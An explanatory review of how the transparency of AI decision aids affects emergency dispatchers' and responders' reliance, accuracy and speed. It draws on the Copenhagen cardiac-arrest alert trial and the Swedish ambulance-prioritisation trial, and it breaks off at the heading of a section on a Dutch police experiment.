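# How AI transparency affects emergency responders' decisions in crises

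## What is AI transparency, and how is its effect on a responder's decision measured?

AI transparency is the degree to which an AI system shows its user how it reached an output, its confidence in that output and what it predicts will happen next. It matters in emergency work because responders (dispatchers, paramedics, firefighters, police officers, emergency doctors and emergency managers) increasingly get advice from decision aids, which are AI or other automated tools that make recommendations but leave the final decision to a person. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, surveyed 740 emergency communications staff and put the share of US emergency call centres that use, pilot or evaluate AI at 42%. The staff wanted AI to start with routine jobs such as transcribing and translating calls.

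Since December 2023, Seattle's fire department has used software from the Danish company Corti to listen to medical 911 calls in progress. When a call looks minor enough, an alert advises the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. The dispatcher has to accept or ignore the advice while the caller is still on the line. A wrong transfer can be grave. In 2022, before the alerts existed, a woman whom a dispatcher had sent to the nurse line waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead. Beekman reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) that transfers rose by 32% with the alerts, but the department had no figures to publish on whether callers fared better or worse. The rise suggests that the alerts change what dispatchers do, but it doesn't show whether the right callers now go to the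 nurse line.

An alert like this could appear alone, with the caller's words that triggered it, or with a confidence score from the software. Does that choice change how much a responder relies on the advice, how often she decides correctly, and how quickly?

### How experienced responders decide under pressure

To answer this, we first need to know how responders decide without a machine. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' service, about 32 difficult incidents. They rebuilt each incident's timeline and marked every point where the officer could have acted differently, finding 156 decision points. The officers made 132 of these decisions in under a minute.

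The researchers found signs that an officer had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, although they had expected to hear about hard choices between options. In over 80% of cases, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and responded in the usual way for that type. Many officers could not name an alternative even when asked, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one.

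This led to the recognition-primed decision model. The commander first matches what he sees, hears and feels to a pattern he has learned over years of fires. From that pattern he gets goals, expectations about what will happen next, and a short list of actions, starting with the most typical. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place. If it works in his head, he gives the order; if it nearly works, he adjusts it; if it fails, he moves on to the next action. He has an action ready throughout, without ever scoring the options against each other.

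One rescue shows the sequence. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass, with two firefighters gripping her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and dropped the idea. A strap, the second standard option, had the same fault. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and he ordered one brought. All this took less than a minute. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so it was too loose for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler.

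Expectations matter as much as actions. In another incident, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the heart of the fire. The water had little effect, the house was growing very hot, and it was strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a mismatch between what he felt and how a familiar type of fire should have behaved.

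The evidence relies on officers' memories and their own accounts of their thinking, and the team did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. The team also did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, so the model describes how experienced people decide but does not show that they decide well. Elser, Koenczoel and colleagues (2026) still used the model as a starting point for work with serving fire commanders in *Investigating Mindfulness and Decision-Making Under Stress Using Immersive Virtual Reality Firefighting Scenarios*.

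A written list of reasons suits someone who is weighing options, but these commanders hardly ever did that. If the whole decision takes half a minute, reading the list also takes time away from watching the fire. The model suggests that a decision aid might work better if it pointed out a cue the commander has missed, or gave him an expectation to check against what he sees, because either would directly help him recognize the situation.

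Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested a display built on this idea. Ten British intelligence analysts used a search tool to work out who owned a mobile phone. Five could also see the goals and limits of each process the tool had run, arranged under the model's headings of goals, cues, expectations and actions. Those five understood how the tool worked better and had fewer pauses of over three minutes between questions. But the groups were tiny, and the task was much slower than handling an emergency call about a heart attack.

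### What a decision aid can show

Engadget's *AI helps Danish emergency dispatchers diagnose heart attacks* (2018) describes a call in Copenhagen, where dispatchers began using Corti's software in 2016. A man had fallen off a roof, and the dispatcher concluded that he had broken his back. The software picked up a faint rattling in the background. An alert in such a call could include any of the following (the wording is invented).

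| What the alert shows | What the dispatcher would see |
|---|---|
| Bare output | "Suspected cardiac arrest" |
| Data used | The seconds of recording that contain the rattle |
| Confidence | "80% sure" |
| Reasons | The rattle raised the estimate a lot; the report of a fall lowered it a little |
| Projected consequences | The man's chances if the caller starts chest compressions now, and the likely harm if the alert is wrong |

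The mark or number in the third row is a confidence display. The fourth row is an explanation, which gives the reasons for one output. This one lists feature contributions, which show how much each input raised or lowered the output.

The most widely used way of sorting such information comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a three-level model adapted from an older theory of how people keep track of a changing situation. In that theory, people perceive the situation's elements, understand what these mean together, and project what will happen next. Their model applies these steps to the machine.

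- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects next: the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Experiments that compare set amounts of such information call these amounts transparency levels, but what each level contains varies considerably between experiments. Uncertainty is the hardest item to assign to a level. The original model attaches it to predictions at level 3, but *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, points out that uncertainty can also apply to a system's data, how it has classified them, and whether the recommended action will work. Two studies that both report adding uncertainty may therefore have added quite different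 information.

Users do not have to go through the levels in order. Chen and colleagues suggested that when time is short, a person may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning in between. This fits well with how the fire commanders decide, since they imagine carrying out an action to predict its outcome. However, the suggestion was a design proposal and was not based on an experiment. Chen and colleagues also warned that each level gives the user more to read and so should increase workload, unless the system also takes over some of the calculation.

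Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, uses "transparency" for disclosing information and "explainability" for clarifying it. For example, playing a rattling sound from a call back to the dispatcher discloses information, and adding that the sound can be the gasping of a person whose heart has stopped clarifies it. A screen full of sensor readings can disclose a lot of information without clarifying any of it.

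The National Academies committee used "display transparency" for live information about what a system is doing and "explainability" for retrospective information about the logic behind an output. The committee thought that people who must act quickly will depend mainly on the live display, while explanations will mostly help them understand the system better for later use. It noted that some researchers think people under heavy load cannot take in even the live display, so they need the information in training beforehand or in a debriefing afterwards. If the benefit of an explanation does come later, an experiment that measures only the decision made straight after it will not detect that benefit.

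### Reliance, accuracy, speed and trust

Reliance is how often a person follows the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Accuracy of use is how well a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Speed is the time from the advice, or from the start of the case, to the decision. Trust is how much people say they believe the decision aid, usually on a rating scale, and it can differ from whether they follow its advice.

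Some researchers divide reliance further. They use "compliance" for acting on an alert and reserve "reliance" for doing nothing because no alert has appeared. The distinction matters in a dispatch centre, where the absence of an alert can also mislead staff.

These measures can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. A dispatcher receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Each concerns a yes-or-no choice, so rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct decision. (In real work it may not: a responder can reject a bad plan and choose another bad one.)

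| | Bare advice | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Advice followed, out of 100 | 90 | 78 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 86 |

When the screen shows reasons, the responder follows the advice less often but makes better decisions. Someone who measured only reliance would see it drop from 90 cases to 78 and might conclude that the reasons had put her off a good tool. Under-reliance does double, from 4 cases to 8, but over-reliance falls from 14 to 6, so her total errors fall from 18 to 14. She would make 80 correct decisions by accepting all the advice, and she makes only two more than that when she judges the advice without seeing the reasons.

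Suppose the reasons take eight seconds to read on each call. Over 100 calls, responders would spend more than 13 minutes reading and make four more correct decisions. Eight seconds matter far more for a stopped heart than for a sprained ankle, so a single figure for speed isn't enough to judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the delay.

Transparency can raise or lower a responder's trust in an AI system. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that it need not raise trust, because a person who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. A higher trust rating therefore doesn't prove that a display works.

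Researchers separate two things that are mixed together in the table: how well she tells right advice from wrong, and how ready she is to accept advice at all. The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice by counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. The formulas are:

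d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −0.5 × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 95% gives about 1.64 and 30% gives about −0.52. A higher d′ means the person discriminates better. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it.

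When the AI gives advice without reasons, the dispatcher accepts 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.12, and c is about −1.08. When the AI also gives reasons, she accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, so d′ rises to about 1.81 and c to about −0.38. The higher d′ means she is better at telling right advice from wrong, and the higher c means she is less inclined to accept advice in general.

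If a display had only made her warier, moving c to −0.38 and leaving d′ at 1.12, she would have accepted about 66 pieces of right advice and 9 of wrong. She would have made 77 correct decisions, fewer than with no reasons at all. A fall in reliance therefore improves her decisions only if d′ rises or if she had been leaning too far towards acceptance. Berger and colleagues show that a negative c, which means leaning towards acceptance, improves decisions when the tool is more accurate than the person.

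The measured effect also depends on which decisions researchers count. A dispatcher who accepts an alert may have already reached the same view on her own, in which case the alert didn't change her decision. Berger and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person's first judgment differed from the AI's advice. Across ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos, people who disagreed with correct advice switched to it 34% of the time, and people who disagreed with wrong advice kept their original judgment 80% of the time.

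Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time alone uses a tool that is right 80% of the time, and behaves at those two rates. If her errors and the tool's are independent, she ends up right about 75% of the time, which is worse than the tool alone. Her c is about +0.63 if we count only the cases where she and the tool disagree, which makes her look stubborn, but about −0.35 if we count every case, which makes her look compliant. Her behavior is the same in both calculations, so values of c from two studies are comparable only if both counted the same kind of case.

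Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why measuring accuracy alone is not enough. In their study, 290 people in Britain judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with various kinds of AI help. Here a hit meant spotting a real theme, so c measured how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, rather than how readily they took advice. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly. The help left the number of errors about the same but shifted them towards false alarms. This shift would matter in a dispatch centre, where a false alarm sends an ambulance to someone who does not need it and a miss can leave a dying person waiting.

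### Which studies can measure what

Field trials, such as those in ambulance dispatch centres, record what responders do in real emergencies. But they seldom vary how much the decision aid shows, and the correct answer may not be known until days later, if ever.

Simulations with serving responders let researchers set the correct answer in advance while keeping some of the pressure of a real incident. In *Integrating Firefighters' Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring*, Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues (2026) had 63 fire commanders manage a basement fire in virtual reality. Some used an ordinary board for tracking the crew's air supply, and others used one that also showed each firefighter's physical strain. The extra information lowered the commanders' mental load in the simpler version of the incident but raised it when a crew member sent a mayday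 call. This is a reason for caution about adding anything to a screen in a crisis. However, the team analysed only how much mental load the commanders felt, and the extra information was about the crew, not the software's reasoning.

Laboratory studies with members of the public sacrifice realism to collect more decisions. Estimating d′ takes many decisions per condition, including enough with wrong advice to show how people handle it. Even in the invented example, the share of wrong advice accepted rests on just 20 cases, so one case changes it by five percentage points. An experimenter can include as much wrong advice as the estimate requires, but no one can responsibly add wrong advice to a live emergency line.

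## What happened when ambulance dispatch centres gave staff AI advice?

Two randomised trials have given dispatchers AI advice during real emergency work, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden. Both models made many mistakes, so the researchers did not have to plant wrong advice. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched six databases up to August 2026 and found 18 studies of AI in this work, of which only these two were randomised trials. In eleven of the others, researchers built a model and checked it against past records, so no dispatcher acted on its output. A recent Norwegian study, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026), combined a retrospective analysis with an exploratory evaluation of a decision aid.

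### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's answers and then talk the caller through chest compressions. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), in which outside experts and the people who had introduced the Copenhagen system assessed it. The city's dispatchers, about 65 nurses and paramedics, were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests. Each took only 10 to 20 cardiac arrest calls a year.

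The software first uses speech recognition to turn the conversation into text. A second model then estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest from the text, recalculating it every second from everything said so far. The probability rises if the caller answers that the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller then mentions blue lips. Once it passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. An earlier version also used background sounds, such as gasping breaths, but the developers restricted it to words because passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alerts.

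Dispatchers could not see which words had triggered the alert or how high the probability was. The protocol required dispatchers to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They could then disregard the alert, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

The trial reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The lead researcher first presented the software at four staff meetings, and for a month all alerts appeared on screen so that dispatchers could get used to them. After that, whenever the software suspected an arrest, a random number determined whether the alert was shown or hidden. The system also logged the time of hidden alerts so that the researchers could compare the two groups on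 the same basis.

The software processed 169,049 calls in those 16 months. A quarter of all calls went unprocessed because the servers were too small. The researchers randomised 5,242 suspected cardiac arrests, then removed 4,588, nearly all because Denmark's cardiac arrest registry showed that no arrest had taken place. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
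|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = .15 for recognition). On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared. When the alert was hidden, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared, so seeing it may have saved them two seconds.

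The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though. The researchers analysed only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert. Even a perfect response to the alerts would therefore have added 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point gain the sample size was chosen to detect. The trial's counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The same dispatchers also handled calls with visible and hidden alerts, so what they learned from the visible ones may have helped them on the other calls. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns", the middle grade on the scale they used.

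### Why a dispatcher might reasonably ignore an alert

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the dispatchers did, and that the dispatchers had failed to comply with it. Across all processed calls, the software caught 85.0% of real arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But fewer than 1% of calls concern an arrest, so even a small error rate on the rest produces many false alarms. Applying the published rates to 10,000 calls gives roughly these numbers.

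| Per 10,000 calls, of which 66 are arrests | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests caught | 56 | 51 |
| False alarms | 258 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 18% | 56% |

The software caught five more arrests than the dispatchers and raised over 200 more false alarms. Using the signal detection measures from the previous section, and counting a caught arrest as a hit, d′ is about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the dispatchers. By this measure, the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other emergencies, and they missed more arrests only because they had a higher threshold for identifying one. If they had accepted as many false alarms as the software raised, they would have caught about 93% of arrests. This calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, which is a strong assumption for such rare events. The dispatchers also heard more of the call, since the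 software usually classified it earlier, and they saw alerts in about half of the flagged calls. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the dispatchers were ignoring software that was better than they were at recognising arrests.

The alerts were least accurate in the cases that Berger and colleagues count, where the dispatcher and the software disagreed. Dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of the 654 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged, and they gave less than the full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 of its 4,283 false alerts. So when a dispatcher ended the call unconvinced, the alert had been right only about once in 29 times, or 3%, far below the 17.8% for alerts in general. The figure is rough because sending a full response isn't quite the same as recognising an arrest.

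Dispatchers also got little practice. If 65 people shared the 2,581 alerts shown during the trial, each saw about 40 in 16 months, and about seven of those were right. At the same rate, the practice month would have given each of them about six alerts, including one real arrest. Zicari and colleagues worried about alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing warnings because most are false. Two or three alerts a month were probably too few to wear anyone out, but a dispatcher who remembered her last five would probably remember four false ones.

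Whether dispatchers were right to ignore an alert depends on what following it would have involved. Asking again about consciousness and breathing takes a few seconds, which is easily justified by a one-in-six chance that the heart has stopped. Sending the full response every time takes far more resources. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that obeying every alert would have added 1,519 ambulance runs with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, and led to the recognition of the 54 extra arrests, or one for every 28 added runs. Survival after an arrest outside hospital is generally below 10%, so the gain might have been a few lives, plus any benefit from starting compressions about 20 seconds sooner in the other cases.

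An ambulance service might well accept that trade-off, but it isn't obvious that a dispatcher should make it on her own initiative when the next caller may need the same ambulance. She would have been wrong to carry on as if no alert had appeared, but if she asked the two questions and the answers reassured her, her doubt was usually justified. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how often dispatchers asked again, so the trial can't distinguish dispatchers who disregarded the alert from those who checked before deciding not to act on it.

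### Would an explanation have helped?

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) considered two possible futures for the Copenhagen system, one in which it kept issuing alerts without explanation and one in which it gave reasons. Two of them had helped initiate the system. The group held four workshops and reasoned from scenarios rather than running an experiment.

They argue that alerts should come with reasons. A dispatcher who disagrees with a bare alert can obey or disregard it, but she has no means of judging it, so they think it doesn't really support her decision. An explanation could highlight the words that contributed most to the alert. She might then see that a phrase she had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the alert depended on a phrase she knew to be harmless. The service could then combine the software's sensitivity to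 possible cardiac arrests with the dispatcher's skill at ruling them out.

If a decision aid gives no reasons for its advice, a service can justify using it only by showing in a trial that it works. But the trial will succeed only if staff already trust the tool enough to act on it. Amann and colleagues thought this was what had gone wrong in Copenhagen. They suggested that if the software gave no explanations, the service would need to teach dispatchers how it had performed in testing and what to do when its advice differed from their own judgement.

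The same paper sets out several objections. The most common methods of explaining a neural network fit a simpler model to its output, and that model may not reflect what the network used. Readers may take a highlighted word for a cause when it is only a correlation. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that explanations did not necessarily make people more likely to follow a model and could make its mistakes harder to spot, possibly because there was too much to read. The Copenhagen software was also proprietary, which limited the methods available. The paper nevertheless concludes that if sound explanations existed that dispatchers could take in at a glance, there would be no good argument against showing them. Most of the disagreement is about whether such explanations are possible.

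The claim that a dispatcher can only obey or disregard an alert that comes without an explanation seems overstated. She can also question the caller, as the protocol required, and the answer is new evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the software. Highlighted words come from a conversation she has just heard, so they would help her mainly by pointing to something she had missed.

In an invented example, a caller says that her husband won't wake up but is breathing, "sort of snoring". Bystanders often mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing, and a busy dispatcher may accept the word "breathing" without checking. If the screen highlighted "snoring", she might ask the caller to describe each breath. But a call about a man who was drunk and asleep could produce the same highlights, so she would need the caller's answer to judge whether the alert was right.

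Explanations also had limited room to improve dispatchers' decisions. An explanation that appears with an alert cannot help with the 15% of arrests that triggered no alert. According to Lee and colleagues, a later analysis of the software's errors linked such misses to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers. Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests that did trigger a visible alert. They could also have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner by accepting each alert as it appeared, but if reading the reasons took eight seconds, as in the earlier example, it would use up 40% of that gain.

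Nobody knows whether dispatchers held back because the software gave no reasons. Zicari and colleagues listed other possible causes: staff may have seen the software as a way to expose their failures, the alert may not have looked urgent enough, or dispatchers, who had helped design it, may have preferred something easy to ignore. These were guesses, and four years later Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that no empirical study had investigated the reasons. She thought explanations were worth trying if they appeared instantly and dispatchers could see at once whether they were plausible.

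Zicari and colleagues recommended explanations too, along with a simpler form of transparency, a warning when a call falls outside what the software can handle. Its developers had trained it on Danish calls, and it did worse with other languages and heavy dialects. A notice that the caller's speech was hard to transcribe would take a second to read and would tell the dispatcher something she could not infer from the alert.

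The software also produced a probability every second, but dispatchers did not see it, so an alert at 95% looked identical to one that had barely passed the threshold. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers did see an indication of the model's confidence.

### The Swedish trial of who gets the next ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on MADLAD, a trial that ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland. Together the two regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. The trial covered adults who needed an ambulance but, in a nurse's judgment, not one with lights and sirens. Several of these patients were often waiting when an ambulance came free, and the dispatcher had to choose who got it.

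A decision in the trial went as follows.

1. The dispatcher checked that nothing else settled the matter, such as distance, a patient lying out in the cold or care staff already on the scene. She then ticked the waiting patients on her screen and pressed a button to compare them.
2. The server calculated a risk score for each patient and randomly assigned the situation to one of two arms. In one arm it displayed advice, and in the other it stored the scores without showing them.
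3. Where advice appeared, a mark showed which patient had the highest score. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low. By clicking on it, the dispatcher could open further information about the assessment.
4. She conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, and then sent the ambulance to the patient she considered most in need.

The model drew on 2,367 inputs, mostly the answers that nurses recorded and words from their notes. It used these to predict four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, treatment by the crew, an urgent drive to hospital, and admission to hospital or death. The risk score was a weighted sum of the four, with half the weight on abnormal findings. In 2019, Spangler and Hermansson had found that scores of this type predicted hospital outcomes better than the priorities dispatchers assigned.

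The researchers judged whether the right patient had gone first using the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals and ambulance crews use to spot patients who are getting worse. It gives up to 3 points each for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, plus 2 if the patient needs extra oxygen, for a maximum of 20. A patient with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 115 (2 points) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point) would score 5, the usual level for an urgent review. Patients in the trial averaged about 3.

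This was a sensible measure because the ambulance crews who took the vital signs didn't know whether the dispatcher had seen advice, and because the model wasn't trained to predict the score. But the score measures only how ill someone is, so a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs can score very low.

The researchers analysed 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients. They counted a decision as correct if the patient who went first had the highest score in the comparison or tied for it.

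| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest patient went first | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Dispatcher chose the model's patient | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, since most situations involved only two patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers beat chance by about 7 percentage points without advice and by nearly 13 with it. They made 1.67 correct choices for each mistake without advice and 2.15 with it. Spangler and colleagues estimated the odds ratio at 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = .047).

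The result is fragile. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with statistical estimates, and they acknowledge that changing the random numbers behind those estimates could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 looks low, as the standard formula calls for about 2,700 to detect the five-point gain they expected. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's overall risk of bias as high. However, a second measure also favoured the advice. The patient who went first was the one with the worst combined result on the four outcomes the model predicted in 69.6% of situations with advice, compared with 63.0% without.

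The effect on behaviour was much clearer. When the advice was hidden, dispatchers' choices matched the model's 54.0% of the time. With so few patients in each comparison, random choices would have matched a little under half the time, so dispatchers' priorities were quite different from the model's. When the advice was visible, agreement rose by 27 points. Correct decisions rose by only 6 points, because when the advice changed a dispatcher's choice, the dispatcher's own choice would often have been at least as good.

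Dispatchers also acted in about half the time. The researchers had not planned this comparison and added it after discussions with staff, so it needs confirmation. A plausible explanation is that the mark helped dispatchers and nurses settle their discussions sooner. The time saved was small compared with the total wait, as the chosen patient waited a median of 29 minutes with advice and 32 without, but it shows that advice with a confidence display need not slow decisions.

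Dispatchers may have sought out the advice. Before exclusions, the arm with advice had 969 situations and the arm without it had 876. The researchers also excluded 350 comparisons in which the dispatcher had sent no ambulance before running another comparison with the same patients, and 200 of these had started in the arm without advice. This suggests that some dispatchers who got no advice tried again. The researchers had expected this and programmed the server to keep an identical group of patients in the same arm, but dispatchers could get around the rule by adding another patient.

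### What dispatchers did with the confidence display

Dispatchers followed red, high-confidence advice in 81.7% of situations and orange advice in 80.3%, a difference well within chance. Spangler and colleagues had predicted that they would follow red advice more often. Red advice was more accurate, though, as the patient the model marked was the sickest in 78.5% of red situations and 67.4% of orange ones.

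Dispatchers' own exceptions to the advice did not make up for treating both colours alike, at least as measured by the early warning score. They overrode the advice in about one situation in five, and on average these overrides made things worse. The researchers estimated that if dispatchers in the advice arm had always taken the marked patient, the sickest patient would have gone first in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%.

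In a second estimate, the researchers used the model's choice wherever the mark was red and kept the dispatchers' actual choices wherever it was orange. This combination would have been correct in 71.8% of situations, almost as often as following all the advice, so nearly all the loss must have come from dispatchers overriding red marks. The last row of this table is derived from the published percentages.

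| | Red (high confidence) | Orange (low confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher followed the advice | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Advice was right | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Dispatcher's final choice was right | about 70% | about 67% |

Overriding the advice worsened outcomes by about 8 percentage points in red situations and by less than 1 in orange ones. A dispatcher who overrode only orange advice would have kept her discretion with almost no harm to patients. A confidence display is meant to encourage this, but this one did not succeed. The estimate is shaky because it depends on only about 50 overrides of red advice, but it suggests that a better display could add up to 3.5 points to the 5.8-point gain from the advice.

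In the blend's hard cases, the orange situations, dispatchers had seen the model's advice and followed it four times out of five. The trial therefore can't be used to estimate how well a system would do if it withheld its advice when confidence is low. Such a system might do worse, because even the orange advice was right slightly more often than dispatchers without any advice were across all situations (67.4% against 62.5%).

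The trial did not investigate why the colours made so little difference, but its design suggests some possibilities. Red usually signals danger in a dispatch centre, so dispatchers could easily have thought a red mark meant that the patient was sicker, not that the model was more confident. Neither colour showed how often such advice was right. Dispatchers could hardly have learned this from experience either, because they would have needed to know the vital signs of every patient in a comparison and then notice an 11-point difference over dozens of decisions. They also made the choice in conversation with nurses, and may not have mentioned the colour when they said which patient the software had picked.

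The colours may also have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. With roughly 330 situations of each colour, the true rate at which dispatchers followed the advice could be anywhere from about 5 percentage points higher for orange to 7 points higher for red. Every dispatcher who saw advice also saw its colour, so the trial compared different situations rather than different displays. Laboratory experiments can test the display's effect better because they can show people the same case with and without a confidence display.

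The effect of the further information behind the mark is even less clear, because Spangler and colleagues don't report how often dispatchers opened it. If they rarely did, the trial tested only a coloured mark. If they opened it often, the extra detail may have contributed to the gain or to the overrides. A log of clicks would take little effort to keep and would show whether dispatchers want more detail when a decision takes a minute or two.

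### Why Swedish dispatchers used the advice and Danish ones did not

The Copenhagen alert came with neither reasons nor a confidence level and changed almost nothing, while the Swedish mark came with a confidence display and optional detail and changed many decisions. The two trials also differed in nearly everything else, so transparency may not explain the difference in results.

| | Copenhagen | Uppsala and Västmanland |
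|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Which patient gets the free ambulance? |
| How the advice arrived | Unasked, during a call | After the dispatcher pressed a button |
| Share of advice that was right | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Main cost of following wrong advice | An unneeded emergency response | A sicker patient waits longer |
| Transparency | Bare alert | Confidence colour, detail on a click |

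False alerts are probably the most important difference. Dispatchers experience advice one case at a time, and five in six Copenhagen alerts were wrong, compared with just over one in four Swedish marks. Measured against chance, though, the Copenhagen alert was more informative. It raised the probability of a cardiac arrest from under 1% to nearly 18%, whereas the Swedish mark raised the probability of a correct choice from 56% to 72%.

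The Swedish advice was also easier to accept. An ambulance was going to somebody anyway, so following the mark used no extra resources. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert could mean sending an ambulance and a doctor to someone who needed neither. The Danish dispatchers were also good at their task and had reason to trust their own judgment. The Swedish dispatchers had a very hard task and were only slightly better than chance at it. They also had a minute or more to talk it over, with nobody waiting on the line for instructions.

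Spangler and colleagues read both trials as showing a need to build trust in such tools, and Lee and colleagues suggest that explanations and displays of uncertainty may help. But neither trial measured trust, and the Swedish confidence display made no detectable difference to what dispatchers did. Based on the Danish figures, reducing false alerts may be a more direct remedy. Blomberg and colleagues also called for this, along with better training and more research on how people and software interact. A service that raised the alert threshold would miss some of the extra cardiac arrests the software detects, so it would have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each one. Explaining the alerts would not remove that choice, and meanwhile dispatchers may have to justify ignoring an alert that turns out to be right.

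Neither trial measured whether the AI advice affected survival. The Copenhagen researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring this would have required several centres or about eight years. The ambulance service put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out.

To isolate the effect of transparency, researchers would have to give every dispatcher the same advice and randomise what appears beside it. To detect the 3.5-point improvement in decisions that an ideal use of the Swedish colours might bring, the trial would need about 5,400 situations, more than four times as many as MADLAD collected in almost four years. A smaller trial could test whether a clearer display changes what dispatchers do. Detecting a rise from 82% to 90% in the share of red advice they follow would take about 270 red situations in each arm. With half of all marks red, that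 means around 1,100 situations in total, slightly fewer than MADLAD analysed.

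## Do police officers and emergency managers decide differently when the AI gives its reasons?

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), gave Dutch police officers AI advice with and without a reason and found no detectable difference in how much the officers trusted it. Officers trusted advice more when it matched what police would normally think. The two dispatch trials compared advice with no advice, so neither could show what a reason adds.

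### The Dutch police experiment

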